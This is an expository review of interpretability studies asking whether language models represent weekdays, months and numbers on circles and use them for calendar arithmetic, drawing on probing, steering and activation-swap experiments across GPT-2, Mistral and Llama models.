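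Seven or twelve points on a circle cannot be split into two independent coordinates, a and b. If a and b were independent, every value of a would occur with every value of b, so the points would form a rectangular grid. A straight line meets a circle at most twice, so the largest grid that fits on a circle has two rows and two columns, or four points. For the exact heptagon, even the best choice of axes leaves 1.95 bits of mutual information between a and b, out of a possible 2.81.

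The same reasoning applies to the network that adds modulo 113. It places each number n on five circles, which together take up ten dimensions. The circles are far from independent, because a number's position on one determines n and therefore its position on the other four. Any two circles share all 6.8 bits of information about n.

No other choice of axes in the ten dimensions splits the code into independent parts. If two parts a and b were independent, the points would again have to form a grid, and the number of points would be the number of values of a times the number of values of b. There are 113 points, and 113 is prime, so one part would have only one value. But the points vary in every direction of the ten-dimensional space, so neither part can be constant. The separability test would therefore count the code as one ten-dimensional object instead of five circles.

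This result is awkward because Nanda and colleagues found that the network computes with each circle nearly separately and combines them only at the end. The definition depends on how the points are distributed, not on how the network processes them. Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition based on whether a subspace can be split without changing the network's answers. They did not make it their main definition because it needs a specific set of prompts, which would rule out a search without labels.

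Adding circles also makes a code more like a mixture. Seven days have three possible frequencies, and a code that uses all three circles with equal radii is a shifted and rescaled one-hot code. A single weekday circle and a full set of three are therefore at opposite ends of the mixture index, although both represent each day unambiguously.

### Searching for circles without labels

Engels and colleagues searched with sparse autoencoders, in which a circle has to show up as a group of dictionary vectors.

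If only two dictionary vectors lie in the circle's plane, the autoencoder needs both to rebuild nearly every point, so the two are active on the same tokens. If more than two lie in the plane, many of them point in similar directions. Either pattern can be used to identify the vectors as a group.

In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on artificial data consisting of points from one circle. An autoencoder with two dictionary vectors used both for every point. One with ten vectors spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point. There was no natural choice of directions, so someone inspecting the vectors one by one could easily mistake them for separate features. In another test, the data came from two circles in perpendicular planes. Grouping the dictionary vectors by direction gave two clusters, one for each plane, and almost exactly recovered both circles.

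For real language models, the search has three steps:

1. Group dictionary vectors that point in similar directions.
2. Rebuild the model's activations from the vectors in one group, with all the others set to zero. Ignore tokens on which no vector in the group is active.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt activations and look for a shape that does not reduce.

Engels and colleagues began with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They divided roughly 25,000 dictionary vectors for layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and looked at about 500 of them. In one cluster the weekdays formed a ring in order, and in another the months did. In a third, the years of the twentieth century also formed a ring in order, although years do not repeat.

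Engels and colleagues also trained their own autoencoders for three of the 32 layers of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral, using over a billion tokens. Each autoencoder had 65,536 dictionary vectors, too many for the clustering method they had used on GPT-2. Instead, they linked each vector to the two closest to it in direction, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters from layer 8 and again found a ring of days and a ring of months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

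The clusters depend on the cut-off for similarity. If it is too low, nearly all the vectors join one cluster, and if it is too high, each vector stays separate. The weekday cluster appears across a fairly wide range in between.

The rings usually lie in the second and third principal components, because the first mostly reflects how strongly a token activates the cluster. *Notes on Geometry Papers* therefore describes the shapes as cones. Each point is rebuilt as a sum of the cluster's dictionary vectors, weighted by how active they are, so doubling every activation doubles the point's distance from the origin. The points for each day thus lie along a ray from the origin, and the seven rays form a cone that looks like a ring when viewed along its axis.

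*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) removes this effect by scaling every vector to length one before applying PCA. It extracts the day and month features from the same layer of Mistral 7B. It also defines a feature differently, as a set of values with a distance between each pair. For example, the week could be the set of seven days, with the number of days between each pair as the distance, regardless of how the activations are distributed.

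Engels and colleagues ranked the GPT-2 clusters by S·(1 − M), which is high when the separability index (S) is high and the mixture index (M) is low. They averaged both indices over four planes, formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. According to *Notes on Geometry Papers*, most clusters had a separability index below 0.2 and a mixture index above 0.4. Out of 1,000 clusters, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

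These high ranks support the view that the rings are unusual. But eight clusters scored higher than weekdays, and the top eleven include one for the word "such" and one for "B", so a high score is not enough to identify a circle. The search still relied on people looking at plots.

### Which models can do calendar sums?

Engels and colleagues wrote two sets of prompts for which a circular representation of days or months should be useful. One set asks for a day, as in "Two days from Monday is", and the other asks for a month, as in "Four months from January is". Each prompt begins with a short sentence introducing the calendar math. Pairing each of the seven days with additions of one to seven days gives 49 prompts, and pairing each of the twelve months with additions of one to twelve months gives 144. They took the day or month with the highest logit as the model's answer.

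They tested GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for both days and months but does no better than chance at modular addition with either. A model can therefore form these circles without being able to use them for addition.

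Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B could do many of the sums when they were phrased with days or months, but were close to chance when the same kind of problem was written as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

The two larger models have similar weekday scores but make very different mistakes. Mistral 7B made no mistakes when adding one or two days and got every sum wrong when adding seven. Of its 18 wrong answers, 13 were one day too early, such as Friday for five days after Monday. Its month errors were also mostly one step short on the circle, with 17 of 19 exactly one month too early.

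Llama 3 8B favoured particular days. Of its 20 wrong weekday answers, 11 were Tuesday, seven Thursday and two Wednesday. It got only three of the 14 sums starting from Thursday or Friday right, and in all three the correct answer was Tuesday or Thursday. Its only mistake with months was to give January for nine months after May, so a general inability to add on a cycle does not easily explain its low weekday score.

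### Changing the day by changing the point

To test whether the models use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the starting day, for example at "Monday" in "Two days from Monday is". In both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the activations at this position form a ring in the first two principal components at many but not all layers. The ring appears here without a strong intensity component, probably because every prompt uses the day in the same way.

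They first needed a plane to work in. At each layer, they reduced the activation x to its five main principal components with a matrix W. They then fitted a linear probe P that maps these five numbers to the day's place on a circle. With d as the number of the day, the probe minimises

Σ‖P·W·x − circle(d)‖², where circle(d) = (cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

For months, 12 replaces 7. These are circles of frequency 1, with the days in calendar order.

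On its own, a good fit is weak evidence that the weekdays form a circle. The probe has five weights for each coordinate and only seven days to place, so it could fit a circle fairly well to many arrangements that aren't circular. The months are a stricter test because there are twelve of them. The plane from the sparse autoencoder is a useful check because Engels and colleagues found it with a search that didn't use the day labels. When they projected Mistral 7B's layer 8 activations on the weekday prompts into this plane, the points formed a clear circle.

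The intervention then replaces the starting day with another day, d′:

x* = x̄ + Wᵀ·P⁺·(circle(d′) − P·W·x̄).

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five components. The paper prints x̄ instead of P·W·x̄ in the last bracket, which can't be right because x̄ has thousands of entries and circle(d′) has two. The formula puts the new activation at exactly the chosen point on the circle and sets everything outside the plane to its average value.

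This is stricter than the usual method, activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. A copied vector for Thursday might carry information about Thursday besides its place on the circle. Engels and colleagues instead built a vector whose only information about Thursday is its angle. Averaging the rest of the vector also prevents the model from recovering the original day from it.

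They tried every possible replacement, six for each weekday prompt and eleven for each month prompt, which gave 294 and 1,584 interventions. For each, they measured the difference between the logits of the original answer and the answer for the new starting day. They compared the results with three other interventions at the same position:

- replacing the whole activation with the one from a prompt that has the new day, which shows how large the effect can be;
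- replacing only its five main principal components in the same way;
- replacing the whole activation with the average, which removes the old day without supplying a new one.

In the early layers, changing the point on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation, in both models and on both tasks. It sometimes worked better than replacing all five components. The evidence was strongest for weekdays. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt, so a later change at the word "Monday" comes too late to affect the answer.

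Two coordinates are thus enough to specify the starting day for the model. This does not show that an unmodified model relies only on them, since the intervention deliberately blocks any other route for that information. The results are also average logit differences, which measure how far the answer shifts but not how often the model's top choice changes.

Engels and colleagues then moved the point away from the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral 7B, they replaced circle(d′) with (r·cos θ, r·sin θ) and tried 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, or 2,100 points in all. They repeated this for several numbers of days to add and recorded the model's top answer each time. The pattern of answers indicated that the model reads the starting day from the angle. This is what one would expect if the model uses the two coordinates together. (They also looked at points between the days, using phrases such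 as "very early on Monday".)

### How common are such features?

Engels and colleagues found three rings among about 500 clusters in GPT-2. Among about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B, they found only the days and the months, and no other shape that was both interpretable and clearly irreducible. They say they do not know whether such features are rare or whether their clustering method misses them. The method depends on how the autoencoder divides up the space, and a person has to recognise the shape in a two-dimensional plot, so they could easily miss a more complicated structure.

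They also acknowledge that they had to relax their definition to apply it to real data, and that their revised superposition hypothesis may not be the best description of how models represent things. They did not find a small group of neurons that carries out the clock algorithm, so it is still unknown how the models get from the starting day's angle to the answer. None of the models they studied had more than 8 billion parameters.

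The interventions also used only one sentence pattern for days and one for months. Gupta and colleagues have since studied weekdays in ordinary writing, using 49,678 excerpts that end in the name of a day.

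## Do the points between two days mean anything?

If the seven days form a continuous scale around a circle in calendar order, the point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent something, such as midnight or an even chance of either day. This is a third claim, separate from the claims that the days are arranged in a circle and that the model uses the arrangement. Both of those could be true of seven separate states with nothing in between. Engels and colleagues tested a grid of angles and radii in Mistral 7B, but their results can't distinguish between these possibilities because they recorded only the model's top answer. A continuous scale and seven separate states would both divide the disc into sectors, one per day.

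### The case for a continuous scale

Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in their plots cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbours. To see whether other phrases would fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane containing the circle of day names. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next, and "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. They concluded that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time. However, the experiment only plotted activations and did not test whether the model uses the shift to determine the time of day.

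Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations along the arcs between days. They asked Llama-3.1-8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation in layer 28 of 32 at the last token, just before the model answers. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points, one for each day, in a space of 64 principal components. They then fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through every point.

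The researchers built a second curve from the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. The square roots of these probabilities give a point on a sphere. The seven averages formed a ring there too. The model gives most of the probability to one day and most of the remainder to that day's neighbours.

Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.89 when straight lines between the activations replaced the first curve. But both curves are interpolated everywhere except at the seven averages, so this test largely compares one fitted curve with another.

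The steering experiment is more direct. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation with 50 successive points between one day and another and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the ring, the probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The outputs' total distance from the output curve was 0.34 for paths along the ring and 0.93 for straight lines. The comparison is not quite even, because the straight-line method replaced the whole activation, while the ring method changed only the 64 components.

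They also worked backwards, starting from a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The activations they found followed the ring moderately well, with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

These results show that the order of the seven points matters for the output, but they are weaker evidence about the arcs between the points. The curve was built to pass through each day's average, so any path along it from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. Those two answers should therefore appear in between, whatever the arcs contain. In *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, describes seven clusters in a rough circle with a path fitted through them.

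The smoothness may also come from the choice of layer. Little computation remains after layer 28, so a gradual change in the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the logits.

### How sensitive is the model at each point?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs between days are part of the representation. They argue that if so, points on the arcs should occur naturally and affect the model as intermediate values would. Their first experiments rely on earlier work about how models respond to small changes in their activations.

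Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts in varying proportions after the first layer. With dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They called the flat stretches stable regions. Untrained networks did not have them, and the jumps became sharper as training went on. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that in GPT-2 Large the jumps are also sharper when more layers separate the change from the measurement. Natural activations tend to lie in the flat stretches, so low sensitivity at a point may indicate that the model normally encounters that point.

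To apply this to weekdays, Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 neutral sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and ran each with all seven days. They averaged the activations for each day at the weekday token in layer 2 and fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues. To steer a sentence, they replaced its activation a with

x = a + σ(u) − c,

where σ(u) is a point on the curve and c is the average for the day in the sentence. This moves the day around the ring and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

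They then measured the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. Its entry Jᵢⱼ gives the change in the i-th number of the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence, per unit of change in the j-th number of the layer 2 activation. A small nudge δ at layer 2 therefore changes layer 28 by about Jδ. The Frobenius norm condenses the table into one number:

‖J‖ = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²).

If the nudge has length ε and a random direction in d dimensions, the average squared response is ε²‖J‖²/d. The norm therefore measures overall sensitivity, weighting all directions equally. Gupta and colleagues estimated the norm at 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, and also measured the response to nudges in particular directions.

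In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensitivity map had seven minima, one at each weekday. The regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the nudge | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
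| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the seven averages | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The effect is large for movement along the ring but modest overall. Llama-3.1-8B is only 12% more sensitive between days than at the days themselves, and in GPT-2 XL the effect is barely present in directions other than along the ring.

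Steering in equal steps around the ring at layer 2 produced a staircase pattern, in which the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a much smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. Gupta and colleagues also saw the staircase on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions when they steered the starting day at layer 2, but the response was smooth when they steered the answer at the last token in layer 28. This second comparison changes both the layer and the token, but the steps also grew across layers in the neutral sentences, which suggests that depth itself matters.

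The staircase might only reflect that English has seven names for days and none for the points between them. The neutral sentences reduce this risk, since weekday names get only 2.1% of the next-token probability there, against 73.9% in the arithmetic questions. Even so, the weekday logits moved a lot as the activation went round the ring. When Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output, the changes became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. Weekday names therefore explain only part of the effect.

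Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the flat stretches, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks natural activations. The higher sensitivity between days could also arise because the fitted curve passes through places where no natural activation lies. Janiak and colleagues found jumps between unrelated prompts too, so the staircase for days would be stronger evidence if a continuous concept, such as colour, did not show one. Gupta and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

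### Could the arcs stand for the time of day?

Gupta and colleagues followed up the "very early" and "very late" result with sentences that give an explicit clock time and then a day. The largest principal component of the activations at the weekday token varied almost entirely with the hour, while the second and third contained the ring of days. When the activations were averaged for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among those averages lay outside the plane of the weekdays. The model thus represents clock time at this token, but in a direction nearly perpendicular to the ring.

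The small part of the shift inside the plane matched what Engels and colleagues had reported. Early hours moved the point towards the previous day and late hours moved it towards the next. But the largest shift was only 6.3°, while neighbouring days were between 44° and 60° apart. If 24 hours filled the average gap of 51.4°, each hour would take up 2.1°, and the largest shift would equal about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the points by similar amounts. The size of the shifts is therefore unremarkable, but this does not explain why early and late hours move the point in opposite directions.

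Gupta and colleagues then used steering to test whether the model uses the shift. They took prompts that stop just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and computed the model's average predicted hour from the probabilities it gave to 625 ways of writing a time. They then moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, which would correspond to about 12 hours on a continuous scale. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours (1.2 minutes).

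Moving in a random direction had almost no effect either. But moving the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" activations, with the part along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later, and moving the opposite way made it 1.8 hours earlier. So the prompts could show an effect of time, but moving along the ring did not produce one.

### Could they stand for uncertainty?

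The smooth transfer of probability in Wurgaft and colleagues' experiment suggests that a point between Monday and Tuesday could instead mean that either day is possible. Gupta and colleagues tested this with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The sentences covered every pair of days in both orders, with five degrees of preference ranging from "always" for the first day and "never" for the second to the reverse. They read the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

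As the wording moved closer to an even split between the two days, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius for "always" and "never" to 0.43 for an even split. The angle to the nearest weekday spoke barely changed, from 0.19 to 0.22 of a day. When the wording favoured the other day, between 76% and 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke.

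A single even-handed sentence thus produced a weaker version of one day rather than a blend of two. Averaging the activations from many such sentences would hide this, because the mean of two clusters lies between them even if no single activation does. Gupta and colleagues therefore analysed the clusters separately. Five other kinds of wording, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern, though activations from the numerical wordings lay closer to the centre.

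The evidence is weakest for adjacent days, the case that matters most, because their two spokes were too close for the clusters to separate cleanly. The experiment therefore mainly rules out arcs that stretch over two or three days.

### Days in ordinary writing

To look for meanings other than time of day and uncertainty, Gupta and colleagues used their excerpts of ordinary writing, each 16 tokens long and ending with the name of a day. They used 16,879 excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the other 32,799.

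Most of the points in the arcs between days were there because the context had moved all seven days together, rather than moving one day towards the next. Activations for the same day had a typical spread of 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 apart, so the arcs looked full. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of every excerpt with each of the seven days. The seven versions of an excerpt formed a ring with nearly the same orientation every time, but its position depended on the preceding words. When they subtracted the average of the seven versions from each activation, the spread fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared.

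English often puts the time after the day, as in "Monday night", but the excerpts don't cover this because each one stops at the day. Adding the later word would not change the activation at "Monday", because these models read from left to right. Measuring the activations at later tokens would not help much either, because the ring shrinks there to about a tenth of its size.

The searches for time, uncertainty and natural text in the arcs also cover only Llama-3.1-8B, while Engels and colleagues found their shifts in Mistral 7B. Still, none of the searches found a use for the arcs, and together with the staircase, these results support seven discrete states as the better description. The circle is still real. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) argue that the way day names are distributed in text can be enough to put the days in cyclic order, without any underlying continuous quantity.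 Gupta and colleagues say that a concept with only seven values may be unusually discrete, so the result may not apply to other curved representations.

### The gaps between numbers in modular addition

Small arithmetic networks have the same limitation in a stricter form. The network that adds modulo 113 never receives an input between 5 and 6. Its training therefore includes no points on the arcs between the numbers on its circles, and strange responses to such points are never penalised.

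The clock formula is defined for every angle, so we can work out what it would do with 5.5. On a single circle of frequency 1, 5.5 lies halfway between 5 and 6, and adding 0 to it gives those two answers equal top scores. But on three of the trained network's five circles (k = 14, 42 and 52), 5.5 falls exactly on the point for 62, and on the other two it is directly opposite that point. If the five circles are weighted equally, adding 0 to 5.5 gives 5 and 6 a score of 2.42 each, but 22 scores higher, at 2.56.

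The formula that describes this network so well for whole numbers would therefore score 22 higher than 5 or 6, the whole numbers on either side of 5.5. Although the network uses its circles, a point between two inputs on a circle does not represent a number between them.

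## Do language models add days and months by moving round the circle?

A small network that has learned addition modulo p turns its inputs into angles and adds the angles. If a language model already represents the months on a circle, it could answer "What month is six months after August?" in the same way. Suppose month n is at 30n degrees, with January as month 1. August is then at 240°, and adding six months, or 180°, gives 420°. This is the same position as 60°, which is February, so going past December needs no extra step.

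Feucht and colleagues tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B in May 2026 and rejected it. They found that, to work out six months after August, the model adds 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does use circles for the addition, but these represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than months.

### What the earlier interventions leave open

The best evidence for rotation came from the interventions of Engels and colleagues on the starting day or month. As an argument for rotation, it has four steps:

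1. At the word for the starting day, the activations form a circle in calendar order.
2. Moving the activation to another day's point shifts the answer towards the one for that day, even with everything outside the plane set to its average.
3. The later layers can therefore read the starting day from its position in the plane.
4. The model therefore finds the answer by rotating that point.

The first two steps are experimental results. The third follows from them, but the fourth does not, because the intervention changes an input, and any method that reads this input from the plane will give the new answer. For example, a model could read the day from the plane and then either look up the result in a memorised table of 49 answers or convert the day to a number and do ordinary addition.

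The interventions also don't test the addition itself, because they change the starting day before the models copy it to the last token. Further patching experiments by Engels and colleagues indicate that MLPs at the last token then compute the answer, around layers 20 to 25.

To check that attention heads were not computing the answer, they took the ten most influential heads for each model and task. They fitted each head's output with one free vector for every starting day and one for every number of days to add. If a head computed the answer, adding a vector for every possible answer should improve the fit. Before layer 25 this usually made little difference, with exceptions such as a head in layer 19, where the share of variance explained rose from 0.40 to 0.66. Most of the early heads therefore seem to carry the inputs without combining them.

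Engels and colleagues also looked for a circle of answers at the last token, but found no obvious one in the main principal components. They then took the layer 25 activations of Mistral 7B and subtracted everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days. The remainder formed a very clear ring in the order of the answers. (The subtraction can't destroy such a ring, because the seven answers for any one starting day average out to the ring's centre.) They suggested that the model might be using something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

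This has the same gap as the fourth step. A rotation would produce a ring of answers, but so could adding ordinary numbers and then looking up the day. To tell these methods apart, researchers have to look at the activations where the model combines the two inputs.

### Circles for ordinary numbers

By 2026 there was good evidence that language models have circles for numbers as well as for days. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition questions with numbers up to 260, such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model got 99.74% of unseen questions right. They converted the output of each layer into scores for the possible answers and applied the Fourier transform to the scores. Periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, along with some much longer ones.

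The long waves give the rough size of the answer, and the short ones determine its exact value. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave of period 2 raises the score of every even number, and a wave of period 10 can raise the score of every number that ends in 8. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 35.9%, and the wrong answers were typically off by 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still correct. When they removed the short waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4%, and the wrong answers were off by less than 6. Removing the long waves from the attention layers or the short ones from the MLP layers made almost no difference.

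The same model trained on addition from random weights had no such short waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy. The small modular networks, by contrast, form their circles with no other training. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so a network can get close to the answer without a circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models that had no special training in addition: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described the activation for a number n as

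helix(n) = C·[n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a fitted matrix. The first entry gives a straight line and the others give circles, so the points form a kind of helix. Period 2 is not really a circle here, since sin(πn) is zero for every whole number. It just puts the even numbers at one point and the odd numbers at the opposite one.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted helix for another number, and measured how much the logit rose for the answer that would be correct with that other number. The helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the other number's full activation and 6.13 for that activation's first nine principal components. The helix's circles without its straight line raised it by 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix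 raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result does not come just from having nine terms to fit.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the sum through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. They concluded that all three models use the clock algorithm.

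That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. They say they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and a helix for a + b at the end does not show which method produced it. The helix also explained less of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models. On three other tasks (integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0), it did worse than ordinary principal components, so it probably leaves out part of how the model represents numbers.

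Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argued instead that language models do arithmetic with many neurons that each follow a simple heuristic, not with a single algorithm. This account may overlap with the circular one, since a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 4 follows a heuristic and also marks a position on a circle of period 10.

The studies also differ on which layers compute the exact part of the sum. In GPT-2 XL the short waves came mainly from attention, while in GPT-J the MLPs did most of this computation. One possible reason is that attention can produce short waves in the scores without doing the addition, since some late heads in GPT-J take the finished sum from earlier MLPs and write it to the output.

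### Where the month meets the number

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, plus ordinary sums such as "6+8=". For each kind of question, they looked for where the model combines the starting item with the offset (the number of months, days or hours to add).

They used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a few directions in activation space that carry one piece of information, for example the starting month. If the columns of a matrix R are these directions, the method replaces the activation h₀ in one run with

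h = h₀ + R(Rᵀh₁ − Rᵀh₀),

where h₁ is the activation from a run on another question. This copies the part of h₁ that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest of h₀ unchanged. Take h₁ from "six months after October" and h₀ from "two months after April". If R carries exactly the starting month, the model should now answer "December", two months after October. The method adjusts R, but not the model, until the answers come out this way as often as possible. The interchange accuracy is the share of new pairs of questions for which they do.

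The activations have 4,096 dimensions, and the search used at most 8 directions for months and weekdays and at most 16 for hours and ordinary sums. The accuracies below are for the last token, just before and just after the MLP in layer 18.

| Task | Starting item, before | Offset, before | Answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
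| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

For ordinary sums, the starting item is the first number and the offset is the second. After this MLP, the accuracy for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. Before the MLP, the model holds the month and the offset as separate pieces of information. After it, the two are hard to change separately, but the answer can be changed as a whole.

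High accuracy alone is not very strong evidence here, because the search is trained to find directions that work. The model answered only 70 of the 98 weekday questions correctly, and the search drew 4,096 pairs from those 70, so the test pairs were made up of questions that also occurred in training. Four separate searches, one for each task, found the change at the same MLP, which is stronger evidence. But the tasks don't match perfectly, since the two numbers in an ordinary sum were already hard to separate before layer 18.

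Feucht and colleagues then looked for the calendar circles, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. They found a circle across the layers at the word for the starting day or month. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs.

This counts against rotation, but the probe might have missed a circle in layer 18 because it covered only the five largest principal components. In Mistral 7B, the circle of answers appeared only after the inputs' contributions were removed. The case against rotation therefore depends more on the next experiment.

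### Swapping sums between arithmetic and calendar questions

If a language model adds months by rotating around a circle of 12, questions whose sums are 3 and 15 should look alike on the circle, since both lead to March. For example, "two months after January" would look like "two months after January next year". If the model first computes an ordinary sum, 3 and 15 should be different at that stage.

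Feucht and colleagues copied the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, but only along the directions that carried the answer in the two tasks. After copying from "six months after August", they expected the model to answer 14, the sum of 6 and 8. The model gave the expected sum, or a number exactly 100 higher, in more than 60% of cases. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both lead to March, and so did questions with sums of 9 and 21, which both lead to September. Copying never made the name of a month more likely.

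The model sometimes gave answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 where the sum was 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has no need to represent hundreds when it adds months. The number circles fit this explanation. Their periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle.

The reverse swap also worked. When the activation from "6+8=" replaced the one in a month question, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the original question was. At layer 18, this succeeded at least 40% of the time for each of the three calendar and clock tasks, and for months it succeeded about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Later layers can therefore convert a sum from an arithmetic prompt into the right month.

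The model gets some month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 10 + 20 = 30 and the answer is June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from wrongly answered month questions into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. When it named the wrong month, then, it had usually added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

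Its accuracy follows the same pattern. It falls as the sum passes each multiple of the cycle length:

| Task | Within the first cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

With months, for example, the first cycle covers sums up to 12 and the second covers sums from 13 to 24. A circle has no special starting point for the year, so a model that adds by rotation should compute two months after December as easily as two months after June.

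However, this pattern may depend on the wording or the version of the model. In Engels and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 8B, the previous version, made only one mistake with months, although more than half of the questions went past December. The pattern in the errors is therefore weaker evidence than the swaps.

### Steering the sum

The swaps show that calendar questions and ordinary sums share a code for the total. To study this code, Feucht and colleagues fitted sine and cosine probes for each period to the totals of ordinary sums. The fit was clearly good for periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. It was also good for a wide range of longer periods, from which they chose 50 and 100, partly because these suit a base-10 system.

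They then used the probes to change the answers to calendar questions. For each period, let s and c be the sine and cosine readings from the two probes, and let r = √(s² + c²) be the distance from the centre of the circle. To change the sum to n′, they computed the new angle θ = 2πn′/T and added

(αr·sin θ − s)·w₁/‖w₁‖² + (αr·cos θ − c)·w₂/‖w₂‖²

to the activation, where w₁ and w₂ are the directions of the sine and cosine probes. The first term changes the sine reading to αr·sin θ and the second changes the cosine reading to αr·cos θ. (The probes are nearly perpendicular, so the two changes barely affect each other.) With α = 1, the point would move to the new angle and stay at its old distance from the centre.

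For "four months after March", the sum is 7. Changing it to 6 should make the model answer "June" instead of "July". On average the method worked for months, weekdays and hours, even though the probes had been trained only on ordinary sums. This is good evidence that the calendar tasks use the same circles, because probes that had only picked up a correlation in the sums probably would not work on those tasks.

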